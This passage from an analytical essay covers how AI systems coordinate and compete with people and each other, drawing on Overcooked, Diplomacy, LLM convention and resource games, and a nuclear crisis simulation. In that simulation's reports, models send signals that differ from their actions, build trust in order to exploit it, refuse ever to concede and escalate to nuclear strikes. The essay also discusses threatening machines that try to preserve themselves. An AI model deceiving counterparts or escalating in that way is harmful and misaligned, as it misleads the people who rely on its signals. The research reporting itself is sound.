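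The lever game also suggests that machines may sometimes coordinate better than people. In the experiment with Swiss officer candidates, matching fell to about chance when the one white slice of a pie paid less than the others. Other-play programs faced almost the same choice and took the lower-paying lever every time. The people had to guess whether their partner would be tempted by the higher prize, while the programs had in effect been trained to assume that nobody could coordinate on a higher-paying lever.

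### Sharing a kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested machines with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it as often as they can. Both get the same reward, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens, about 16 games in each. They trained one program to imitate a human player using half of the records, and a second imitator using the other half. Another program then learned to cook alongside the first imitator, while others learned only alongside machines like themselves. In the test, each of these learners cooked with the second imitator.

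The programs trained by self-play scored very well with their own copies and much worse with the second imitator. The imitator's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because a program trained directly with it scored far higher. The program trained with the first imitator came closer to that higher score than the self-play programs did.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of program. The program trained with a human imitator did better than the self-play methods in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in the simulation, probably because people adapted. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs usually kept going round one way, bumping into the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited for soup from it while the person filled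 the other.

Wrong expectations about the other player do more harm in cooperation than in competition. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a machine in a zero-sum game expects a good opponent and chooses a move worth 3, but gets 7 because the person blunders. In the cooperative version, it tries for 8 and gets 1 because the person doesn't do what its plan required. A superhuman machine that assumed its partners were also superhuman would often make this mistake. Having a model of the partner isn't always enough to prevent such failures, since a planning program that relied on an inaccurate model got stuck in loops.

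Partners may also differ in what they want. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup. The machine has practised with varied partners, but all of them aimed for the highest score, so it adds onions and the mixture is worth nothing.

Practising with partners who follow different conventions can help a machine coordinate with strangers. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Of the four programs tested, only the one trained this way beat 3.25, the average score people got with an expert human partner. The evidence for its lead is thin (p = 0.045), but the result suggests that a machine doesn't have to know its partner's convention beforehand if it has learned to cope with enough others.

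### Seven players and two styles of Diplomacy

In Hanabi and Overcooked, all players want the same result. Diplomacy is closer to strategy as Clausewitz knew it. Seven players simultaneously move armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, so a player without allies is at a serious disadvantage.

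*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play to play Diplomacy without messages between players. A turn can have more than 10²⁰ possible actions, so DORA considered a small set of candidate moves, worked out an approximate equilibrium among them, and searched for better moves near the ones it favoured. It became superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria.

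In seven-player games, DORA's results depended on which programs it played against. A single program trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also underperformed against six programs trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and that self-play can settle on one that doesn't fit how people play.

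Diplomacy is still a game with a fixed prize, since one player's gain is always a loss to the others. But with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from what the others do together, as in the three-player coin game. The two-player result did not reveal this weakness, so a forecaster who had watched DORA beat people as Austria might have expected it to dominate a seven-player game.

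*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a way to combine strength with human habits. A program first learns to imitate people, and then looks for better moves while paying a penalty for departing from what people would do. If people choose move *a* with probability τ(*a*) and the program values it at *u*(*a*), the best compromise is to choose *a* with a probability proportional to

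τ(*a*) × e^(*u*(*a*)/λ),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose people attack 90 per cent of the time and retreat 10 per cent, and the program thinks retreating is worth 1 more. With λ = 1, it retreats about 23 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.2, it does so about 94 per cent of the time. Earlier work had found that programs with such a penalty could predict human moves at least as well as pure imitators while playing much better.

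Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, used this approach and also negotiated in English. It learned from records of human games and messages. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. The comparison with DORA is imperfect because only Cicero could talk. But both programs fit the pattern from the card game and the kitchen, where machines worked better with people if their training had prepared them for partners unlike themselves.

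### Working out a stranger's habits

Most of these programs had fixed strategies, but a stranger with time to watch can learn. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of the letters A to D. Bob sees the letter and either guesses the number or passes. A right guess scores 1 point, a wrong guess −1 and a pass 0. Bob then learns the number. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, and there are 24 possible codes that give every number a different letter.

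If Bob knows that Alice uses one of the 24 codes, he can learn it quickly. The first letter he sees could mean any of four numbers, so a guess is worth ¼ − ¾ = −½ on average and he should pass. The next new letter has three possible meanings, so a guess is worth −⅓ and he should pass again. The third new letter has two, so a guess is worth 0. Once he learns what that letter means, he knows the whole code. He gives up about three rounds and averages about 13 points out of a possible 16, without starting from a shared convention.

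Programs don't always find this solution. When Ni and colleagues trained one Bob with a growing pool of Alices, it drifted towards a fixed compromise that suited none of them well. Their alternative method sorts practice partners into groups that play well together and trains a specialist for each group. When it meets a new partner, it infers from the partner's behaviour what they intend to do next, such as pick up an onion, and uses the specialist for the group the partner most resembles. In Overcooked, this method matched or beat a single generalist in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't.

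The new partners were strangers only in a limited sense. All were programs trained by the same method with different rewards, and Ni and colleagues didn't test human partners. A partner unlike any of the groups would bring back the grain-of-truth problem, because the machine would be choosing among specialists for other players.

### Language models among themselves

Language models are not complete strangers to people or to each other, because they were trained on overlapping collections of human writing. The phrase "heads or tails", for example, appears many times in that writing. Even so, some early models had difficulty settling into a simple routine.

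In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had models play many small games repeatedly, including the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to meet but prefer different places. It resembles Schelling's version of heads or tails with unequal prizes. The fair solution over many rounds is to take turns. GPT-4 did not adapt to a partner that alternated, but it coordinated better when told to predict the partner's choice before choosing. This suggests it could recognise the pattern but didn't act on it unprompted. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may do better.

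Groups of models can also form conventions without being given one. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) repeatedly paired members of a group and had each choose a name from a list. Both gained if they matched and lost if they didn't, and they remembered only their own recent rounds. Whole groups came to use the same name, although no member could see the group. Some names became the convention much more often than others, even when individual models had no initial preference for them. A minority that consistently used a different name could also get the rest of the group to adopt it.

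A forecaster who tests one model on its own may not learn which convention a thousand of them will adopt. A better test would be to run the whole group many times, count how often each convention wins, and then check whether a few members that always use a different convention could overturn the winning one.

### Sharing something scarce

Sometimes players have to avoid making the same choice. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested small groups of language models on a puzzle of this kind. Each round, every model chooses whether to request one unit of a limited resource. If the requests don't exceed the capacity, models that made a request gain a point and those that held back lose one. If the requests exceed the capacity, the scoring is reversed. The models couldn't communicate and weren't told that the others were language models.

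When four models shared a system that could handle two requests per round, groups of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent. If each model had tossed a coin to decide whether to make a request, they would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that the models made the same choices because they saw the same recent history and reasoned about it in the same way.

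Correlation can't be the whole explanation. If the four made two requests a round on average, three or more could do so in at most two-thirds of rounds, because three requests in more than two-thirds of rounds would already raise the average above two. So the larger models must also have asked too often. The scoring encouraged this, since the models had to maximise their own points and not to prevent overloads. Suppose four selfish players each make a request independently with probability *p*. They are in equilibrium when requesting and holding back are equally likely to win, which happens when

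(1 − *p*)²(1 + 2*p*) = *p*³.

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.65, which overloads the system about 57 per cent of the time. The smaller models did roughly as well, but the larger ones did clearly worse.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak evidence because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities the models were given. In groups of three with a capacity of one, larger models told to be optimists overloaded the system 89 per cent of the time, while those told to be cautious did so only 25 per cent of the time. Two sentences of instructions therefore made more difference than model size. The experiment does show that capable models can do worse than a coin toss on some problems, but not that greater capability causes the failure.

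Communication might help machines coordinate, but it doesn't guarantee success. Mori and Johnson describe a study by Takata and colleagues in which 20 language-model agents could talk to each other. The agents formed social groups, and their attendance at an imaginary bar settled slightly above its capacity.

### Do copies coordinate more easily?

Copies should usually find it easier to match and harder to spread out. Suppose one model answers a question with option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and another does so with probability *q*ᵢ, and they answer independently. Two copies of the first match with probability Σ*p*ᵢ², two copies of the second with probability Σ*q*ᵢ², and one of each with probability Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. The mixed pair can never do better than the average of the other two, because

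½(Σ*p*ᵢ² + Σ*q*ᵢ²) − Σ*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ = ½Σ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²,

and a sum of squares can't be negative. If one model names Paris 80 per cent of the time and London 20 per cent, while the other names them 30 and 70 per cent of the time, then two copies of the first match 68 per cent of the time and two copies of the second 58 per cent. A mixed pair matches only 38 per cent of the time.

Copies that know they are copies can coordinate even better. If each gives the answer it thinks it is most likely to give, they will nearly always agree. But because they tend to make the same choice, they have more trouble when they need to take different jobs.

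Two systems built on the same model may also be less alike than they seem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds its instructions, runs its tools and manages its state. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses may work from different information. They would still share many habits, but a forecaster couldn't assume they would always do the same thing.

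Likeness makes the average member of a group easier to predict, because people can study one copy and apply what they learn to the rest. It makes the group as a whole riskier to bet on. Suppose each of *N* machines chooses to attack with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of their choices. The variance of the number that attack is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

With 100 independent machines and *p* = 0.6, the average number that attack is 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correlation of only 0.1 leaves the average unchanged but raises the standard deviation to about 16. If the machines are perfectly correlated, either all of them attack or none do.

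Similar machines also tend to have the same weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) warns of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. It also warns that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them, so agreement among ten similar machines may be worth little more than the opinion of one. An enemy who found a way to mislead one machine in a fleet of copies could probably mislead the rest.

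### What would settle the matter

If two language models from different companies try to name the same city and both say Paris, they may have reasoned well about each other or just been trained on the same text. To tell which, researchers would need systems that share no training data. They could then compare how well a model coordinates on the same problems with a copy of itself, another model from the same company, a model from a different company, a system that shares none of its training data, and a person.

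Some problems should have an answer that stands out because of the game's structure, such as the smallest number or the odd lever. Others should depend on custom, as heads or tails does. Each system should also answer without a partner, as some of Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's participants did, to show whether trying to match someone changes its answers. If intelligence can replace convention, capable strangers should match on both kinds of problem at the first attempt. If it can't, they should match on the structural problems but only about 1/*n* of the time on the customary ones, where *n* is the number of options, and improve only as they build up a history together.

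Complete separation would be hard to achieve. Two language models trained on different libraries would both have learned from people, and two programs trained without human data might share a learning method or a designer's idea of how to describe the game. DORA had no human data, but it played a game that people had invented. Experiments could reduce the overlap in steps and measure how quickly first-round matching falls. If matching stayed well above chance on the customary problems as the overlap approached zero, that would be strong evidence against the claim that coordination needs a shared convention or history.

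## Do language models anticipate opponents as people do?

Unlike a partner in Hanabi, an enemy may want you to misread its signals. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how language models cope with enemies by having three models lead rival nuclear powers through a series of simulated crises. Before every move, each model had to write down what it expected the other side to do, so Payne could compare about 650 forecasts with what the other side did.

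### How the crisis game worked

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One side had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

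Each turn had three steps. The model first assessed the situation, including its opponent's honesty and its own skill at making such judgments. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The two sides acted simultaneously. Each could look back at the other's signals and actions over the last five turns, and major betrayals stayed in its memory for longer.

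The models chose from 30 options. Payne gave each option a number, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Returning to pre-crisis positions was 0, a full-scale conventional assault was 80, a limited nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Eight concessions had negative numbers, down to −95 for complete surrender. In general, the side that chose the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got five points ahead in territory won outright.

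### How good were the forecasts?

Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne's main text gives these figures for games without a deadline, but his appendix gives them for all 21 games. GPT-5.2's forecasts were too optimistic, as its opponents' actions were on average 43 points higher than it forecast. Gemini's were too pessimistic by an average of 55 points, and Claude's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out.

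These averages are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Twelve options lie between 0 and 100, while the single step from a nuclear threat to a limited nuclear strike is another 100 points. Payne also found that Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the truth 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. But a forecaster who always said "border incursions" (50) would pass this test whenever the opponent did anything from going home to launching an all-out conventional war. Payne doesn't report how well a simple rule would have done, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action, so it isn't clear how much the models gained by reasoning about each other.

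The models often described each other shrewdly. Claude called GPT-5.2 a bluffer that repeatedly did less than it threatened, and GPT-5.2 expected Claude to skip steps on the escalation ladder when that suited it. Claude often did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2, which valued restraint, made the very human mistake of attributing this to poor self-control. Payne thinks Claude did it deliberately.

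### Saying one thing and doing another

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals on 75 per cent of turns, Claude's on 72 per cent and Gemini's on 50 per cent. A match again meant a difference of no more than 50 points, so a full-scale assault (80) counted as matching an announcement of large military exercises (40).

Claude seemed to build up trust and then exploit it. When its action was below 200 on the scale, it matched its signal 84 per cent of the time. It went beyond its signal in 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Some of this pattern could arise without any plan, because the options are further apart higher up the scale, which makes a match harder. Payne also seems to have sorted the turns by the action Claude took, and a player's most extreme actions will tend to be the ones that overshot its signals. Claude's written reasons are better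 evidence of intent. On one turn, quoted in Payne's summary of the study, it explained that its rival probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit the mistake.

Random accidents also complicate these figures. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, which included even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace the action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The game disclosed the accident only to the model whose action it replaced. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and the match rates above imply that the models exceeded their signals by at least 50 points a little over 100 times. Payne's listing of one game shows a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, although the model had chosen 725 and an accident raised it to 1,000. If he recorded the other accidents in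 the same way, they could account for up to four in ten of these apparent deceptions.

It is also unclear what a false signal could achieve, because Payne's appendix describes the timing of signals in two ways. In one passage, rivals must decide whether to trust a signal before they see the action. In another, they see the signal and the action together, on the next turn. If the second is right, a lie could affect a model's reputation but couldn't mislead anyone about the move it accompanied.

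### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 ended at a fixed deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The results against other models were very different:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
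| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

When games had no deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint, acted with restraint and slowly lost ground to opponents that had learned they could safely go further. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game over mineral deposits, it launched a nuclear strike on the last turn and won. It had reasoned that it was behind with no later turn in which to recover, and that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat.

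In two games, GPT-5.2's opponents underestimated how far it would escalate. On turn 19 of a game with a 20-turn limit, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it said and forecast a purely conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In the other game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast at most a demonstration blast. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

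Suppose an opponent has held back for 18 turns in a row. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that it will hold back again by adding one to the number of times it has done so and two to the number of chances it had, which gives 19/20, or 95 per cent. That is a sensible estimate if the next turn is like the others. But if the next turn is the last and the opponent is losing, holding back means certain defeat, and the opponent no longer has a reputation to protect. A forecaster would then predict better by ignoring the opponent's record and looking only at the score and the number of turns left.

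In both games the losing forecaster had the relevant facts, and Claude even mentioned the danger. Both erred by giving the opponent's past behaviour more weight than its present situation. Payne gives no separate error figures for the deadline games, so the claim that forecasts became worse rests on examples he picked because they failed. Those examples don't show how often a model correctly ignored a similar warning sign.

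### No concessions

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules alone may explain why the models did not concede. A side that chose a lower number than its opponent generally lost territory, territory decided the winner, and the scoring did not reward a side for ending the crisis peacefully. The scenarios also discouraged conceding. In one, allies would desert a leader who backed down. Another included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A person who took these instructions seriously might not have conceded either.

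Opponents usually didn't back down after a threat. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent reduced its level of escalation on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. It did so after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. For actual nuclear strikes, Payne's two counts give 18 and 14 per cent. We can't tell from these figures whether the threats helped, because Payne doesn't say how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them.

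### How far to trust the study

The number of games is small, but the reversal is unlikely to be pure luck. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models. If the deadline had made no difference, the chance of all six wins coming in the eight deadline games would be about 3 per cent. The same calculation for Claude also gives about 3 per cent. These results are not independent, because Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other in six of the games.

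It is less clear that the deadline itself was responsible. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers, while those with one included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. He also reports that GPT-5.2 still held back in early rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario, before he enforced the deadline. That suggests the deadline was responsible, but a better test would play every scenario with and without one.

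The study is also weak evidence that models think about their opponents spontaneously, because the instructions required them to assess the opponent, predict its move and explain how their own action related to that prediction. The instructions may also have shaped the models' apparent personalities. Gemini, which Payne nicknames "The Madman", described its style as "intuitive with bravado", the exact phrase the instructions used for the leader it was playing. But the instructions can't fully explain Gemini's personality, because GPT-5.2 played the same leader and, by Payne's count, never presented unpredictability as a strategy.

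The accidents attracted the sharpest criticism. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that they could make an action more extreme but never less. Three games included an all-out nuclear attack. In two of them, an accident had turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into the attack, while Gemini chose the third deliberately. Payne reports this clearly, but elsewhere he cites GPT-5.2's two cases as proof that it was "willing" to launch such an attack.

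News coverage focused on the use of nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) is typical. According to the LessWrong post, though, even the most aggressive model chose a nuclear strike or something higher on the scale in no more than 11 per cent of its actions. The two figures are compatible because an average game had about 31 actions. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. Payne had no human players, so the results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been in the same game.

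Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when the study appeared, and the companies behind all three models have since released stronger ones. Payne told Axios that things were changing so fast that people should be sceptical of anyone who claims with great certainty what AI will never do. The same caution applies to predictions of what the next models will do.

### Experts, prisoners and poker players

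Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) included the human comparison that Payne's study lacks. They ran a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 107 national security experts playing in teams, and had language models simulate the same teams. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to take proper account of differences between opponents. The last finding seems to conflict with Payne's own study, in which models wrote shrewd character sketches. The models in his game were newer and had many turns to watch each other, which may explain some of the difference.

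In an earlier study, from 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from the same three companies in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game that the fishing crews play, and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. By Payne's summary, Gemini ruthlessly exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where it was disastrous for them, and Claude was flexible. He sees the same characters in the crisis game, although he used newer models there. If a company's models keep a recognisable character from one generation to the next, a forecaster could learn it, much as Frederick learned Daun's. But when a deadline approached, anyone who relied on GPT-5.2's reputation for cooperation would have made the same mistake as Gemini.

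*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) gave models more time to learn how their opponents played. Three copies of Claude played 100 hands of poker in each of 20 sessions, and in half of the sessions they could keep notes from one hand to the next. Agents with notes progressed from simple labels such as "aggressive player" to predictions of what an opponent would do in a given position. Some also reasoned about how an opponent saw them, for example that it would believe their bluff because it thought they were cautious. Agents without notes showed none of this. Part of that gap may come from the method, because Lin and Hou graded the agents' notes and had much less to grade for agents that weren't allowed to keep them.

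The notes also seemed to affect play. Agents that kept them departed more often from a standard sound strategy, apparently to exploit particular opponents, and in up to 18 per cent of hands they bluffed because they expected a specific opponent to fold. Yet their descriptions of opponents weren't very accurate. Only 31 of 56 labels (55 per cent) were right about the direction in which an opponent differed from the others, a result that chance could easily produce. The strongest labels did tend to go to the players who differed most, and there may have been little real difference to find, because all the players were copies of the same model. The agents reasoned about their opponents in some depth but often got them wrong, as human poker players sometimes do.

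### Where the human habits come from

The models in Payne's game discussed credibility and saving face as human strategists do. GPT-5.2 was also prone to wishful thinking, and models mistook their rivals' accidents for deliberate aggression, both familiar human failings. Their readiness to use nuclear weapons looks less human, because no government has used them in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He adds that people may be less restrained than they appear, since no crisis between great powers has yet tested the limits of their restraint.

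Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer an explanation based on training data rather than emotion. Models learn from writing on nuclear strategy that is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and keep their doubts private. A model that faithfully imitates the written record could therefore be more warlike than the people who wrote it. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but haven't tested it. They also argue that we can use such games to learn about language models, but not about how human leaders would behave.

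The three models' training data must have overlapped heavily, so human text can't easily explain why they played so differently. Payne hypothesises that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model is adjusted to give the kind they prefer. Raters tend to like diplomatic answers. In his view, this training sets a high threshold for violence but doesn't forbid it, and a deadline can lead the model to cross that threshold. Even then, GPT-5.2 aimed its nuclear strikes away from population centres. Payne admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this explanation, because the underlying models may differ in other ways.

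An earlier experiment fits the hypothesis. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a war game in which five older language models all escalated to some degree. The only model without this kind of training was the most escalatory and unpredictable. One model is very little evidence, and it may also have differed from the other four in size or quality. Researchers could settle the question by having one model play the same games before and after each stage of its training.

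### Will the likeness last?

The effect of reinforcement learning on a language model should depend on what is rewarded. Training on people's ratings pulls a model towards behaviour that people approve of, while training on success at a task, such as winning a game or making a program run, favours whatever works, whether or not a person would do it. DORA, for example, taught itself to play Diplomacy in a way that didn't fit with how people play. If companies train language models more and more on success alone, without a penalty like the one that kept later Diplomacy programs close to human play, the models' behaviour should drift away from people's.

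That drift would probably affect some habits more than others. Training for success should preserve a concern for reputation, which helps in repeated play. But it should weaken habits that make a model lose games, such as escalating out of wounded pride or expecting others to be as restrained as it is. This argument rests on how such training works, and the experiments above don't test it. If it is right, the machines would come to resemble the alien strategists of Payne's 2018 book only where the human habit was a handicap.

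A machine can also stop behaving like people and still be able to predict them. As long as it has human opponents or customers, its success depends partly on anticipating them, so training it to succeed should improve that ability. People who notice that a machine no longer behaves like them might wrongly conclude that it can no longer predict them.

### Who will predict whom?

This raises the possibility that machines will come to predict people better than people can predict machines. The best evidence that machines can predict people well comes from Manning and Horton, whose tuned agents predicted people's first choices in 1,500 new games better than Nash equilibrium did. On average, the agents also gave those choices 1.54 times as much probability as the untuned language model did. So the model had learned a good deal about people from its training, but Manning and Horton needed a theory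 of how people reason and some human data to make use of it. When they instead told the model to act like various historical figures or personality types, the results sometimes fitted one game but failed to carry over to others.

Predicting how a crowd will divide on its first move is much easier than predicting one president in the tenth week of a crisis, because individual quirks average out across the crowd and nobody in it is trying to deceive the forecaster. The poker agents had to predict particular opponents, and they struggled. There is no good evidence yet that language models can predict an individual human adversary better than an experienced diplomat can.

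People trying to predict a machine may have a different advantage, because they can rehearse against a copy of it, as KataGo's attackers did. Suppose a government has a copy of a rival's negotiating system and wants to know whether it will attack on the last day before a deadline. The government can put the system in that position 1,000 times, which it couldn't do with a president. If the system attacks in 700 of those runs, the government can estimate the chance of an attack at 70 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. This works only if the government closely reproduces the rival's instructions and data, because in Payne's games a change of scenario alone could turn a passive model aggressive.

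A model's written reasoning helps predict its actions less than one might hope. In Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but threatened to destroy cities on the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was aware of its own errors but wasn't correcting them, and then kept making them. Someone who read either note might have expected the model to change course.

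Models also have an advantage because they change faster than people do. Most of what a model learned about human pride from old books is still true, but what people learn about a model may be out of date within months, when its owner replaces it. People can narrow that gap by testing each new model as soon as it appears, if they can get access to it. If a rival relied on a commercial model, anyone could rehearse against it. A model that the rival trained in secret would be as hard to rehearse against as a president and, unlike a president, would have no biography to study.

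## Would superhuman strategists threaten and fight?

A government that can't rehearse against a rival's machine might still hope to frighten it with threats. Threats depend more directly on what the other side wants than almost anything else in strategy does, so conflict is a good test of how much people can say about a machine without knowing what it wants.

### Threatening a machine whose wants are unknown

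In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force means taking or holding something, which works if the enemy is too weak to resist. Coercion means threatening to hurt the enemy so that he gives something up or leaves it alone. Deterrence is coercion meant to stop someone from acting. A threat works only on someone who can feel pain or has something to lose, whereas brute force also works on weeds and floods.

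Suppose a machine would gain *g* by seizing a port, and a government threatens to destroy a data centre if it does. The machine would lose *L* if the data centre were destroyed, and it thinks the government would carry out the threat with probability *q*. The threat works if the expected loss, *qL*, is greater than *g*. If *g* is 30, *L* is 100 and *q* is one half, the expected loss is 50 and the machine leaves the port alone.

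Schelling added that the victim has to believe he will be spared if he complies. If the machine thinks the government will destroy the data centre with probability *r* even if it complies, the threat works only if (*q* − *r*)*L* is greater than *g*. With *r* at 0.3, the left side falls to 20 and the machine seizes the port. So if the government seems determined to destroy the machine regardless, the machine has no reason to hold back.

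The probability *q* is the machine's opinion of the government, so the government can try to influence it. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the side that made it, as long as the other side believes it. But *g* and *L* depend on the machine's aims. A government threatening another government can estimate them, because ministers nearly always value their cities, their armies and their own hold on power. If a machine keeps copies of everything elsewhere, the data centre may be worth almost nothing to it, and threatening to destroy two such data centres would be no better. Making an enormous threat isn't safe either, because the machine may not believe it, or may believe it and attack first.

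Instrumental convergence helps a forecaster guess what kind of threat might work, but not how large it has to be. Almost any machine with unfinished work would lose something if it were destroyed or lost its electricity. A machine calculating digits of pi will always have unfinished work, while one whose only goal is to deliver a bottle of milk by this evening may have nothing left to lose tomorrow.

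Schelling compared threats to drivers meeting at a junction, each hoping that the other values his car enough to give way, and remarked that this doesn't work against an unmanned vehicle. A machine that chooses its actions by their effect on its aims can respond to a threat, but the other driver has to guess what it values. Even in the 2026 crisis simulation, where the rules given to the models defined winning, opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of explicit threats.

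Defence, by contrast, doesn't require knowing what the attacker wants. A computer with no network connection is equally hard to reach over the internet whether the intruder wants money or wants to compute prime numbers. But defence, like other uses of brute force, depends on relative strength, and people would probably be weaker than a superhuman machine. Brute force also can't secure anyone's cooperation. In one of Schelling's examples, you can knock a man out by force alone, but to make him walk to jail you need a painful hold that eases when he walks.

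### Why rational enemies should usually find a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when both know that war is costly. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both sides prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

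This result requires very few assumptions about the minds involved. Both sides must know that some true probability of victory exists, neither can be fond of gambling, both must lose something by fighting, and they must be able to divide the prize or compensate each other for it. If two machines meet these conditions, a forecaster can say that a peaceful deal exists without knowing why either machine wants the prize. Finding the exact range of such deals is harder, because the costs in the formula are measured against the value each side places on the prize. A machine that values the prize very highly has a low *c* even if the war would destroy most of its equipment.

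Disagreement about who would win can eliminate the range of deals that both sides would accept. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, it will demand at least 0.7. If B believes A's chance is 0.4, it will offer at most 0.5, so no deal satisfies both.

Fearon didn't think this was a full explanation. Two rational parties with the same information should make the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from something one knows and the other doesn't. They could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but each has reason to mislead the other. In 1904, for example, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at even if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't have corrected the Russians by boasting, because the Russians had no reason to believe the boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the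 plan less likely to work.

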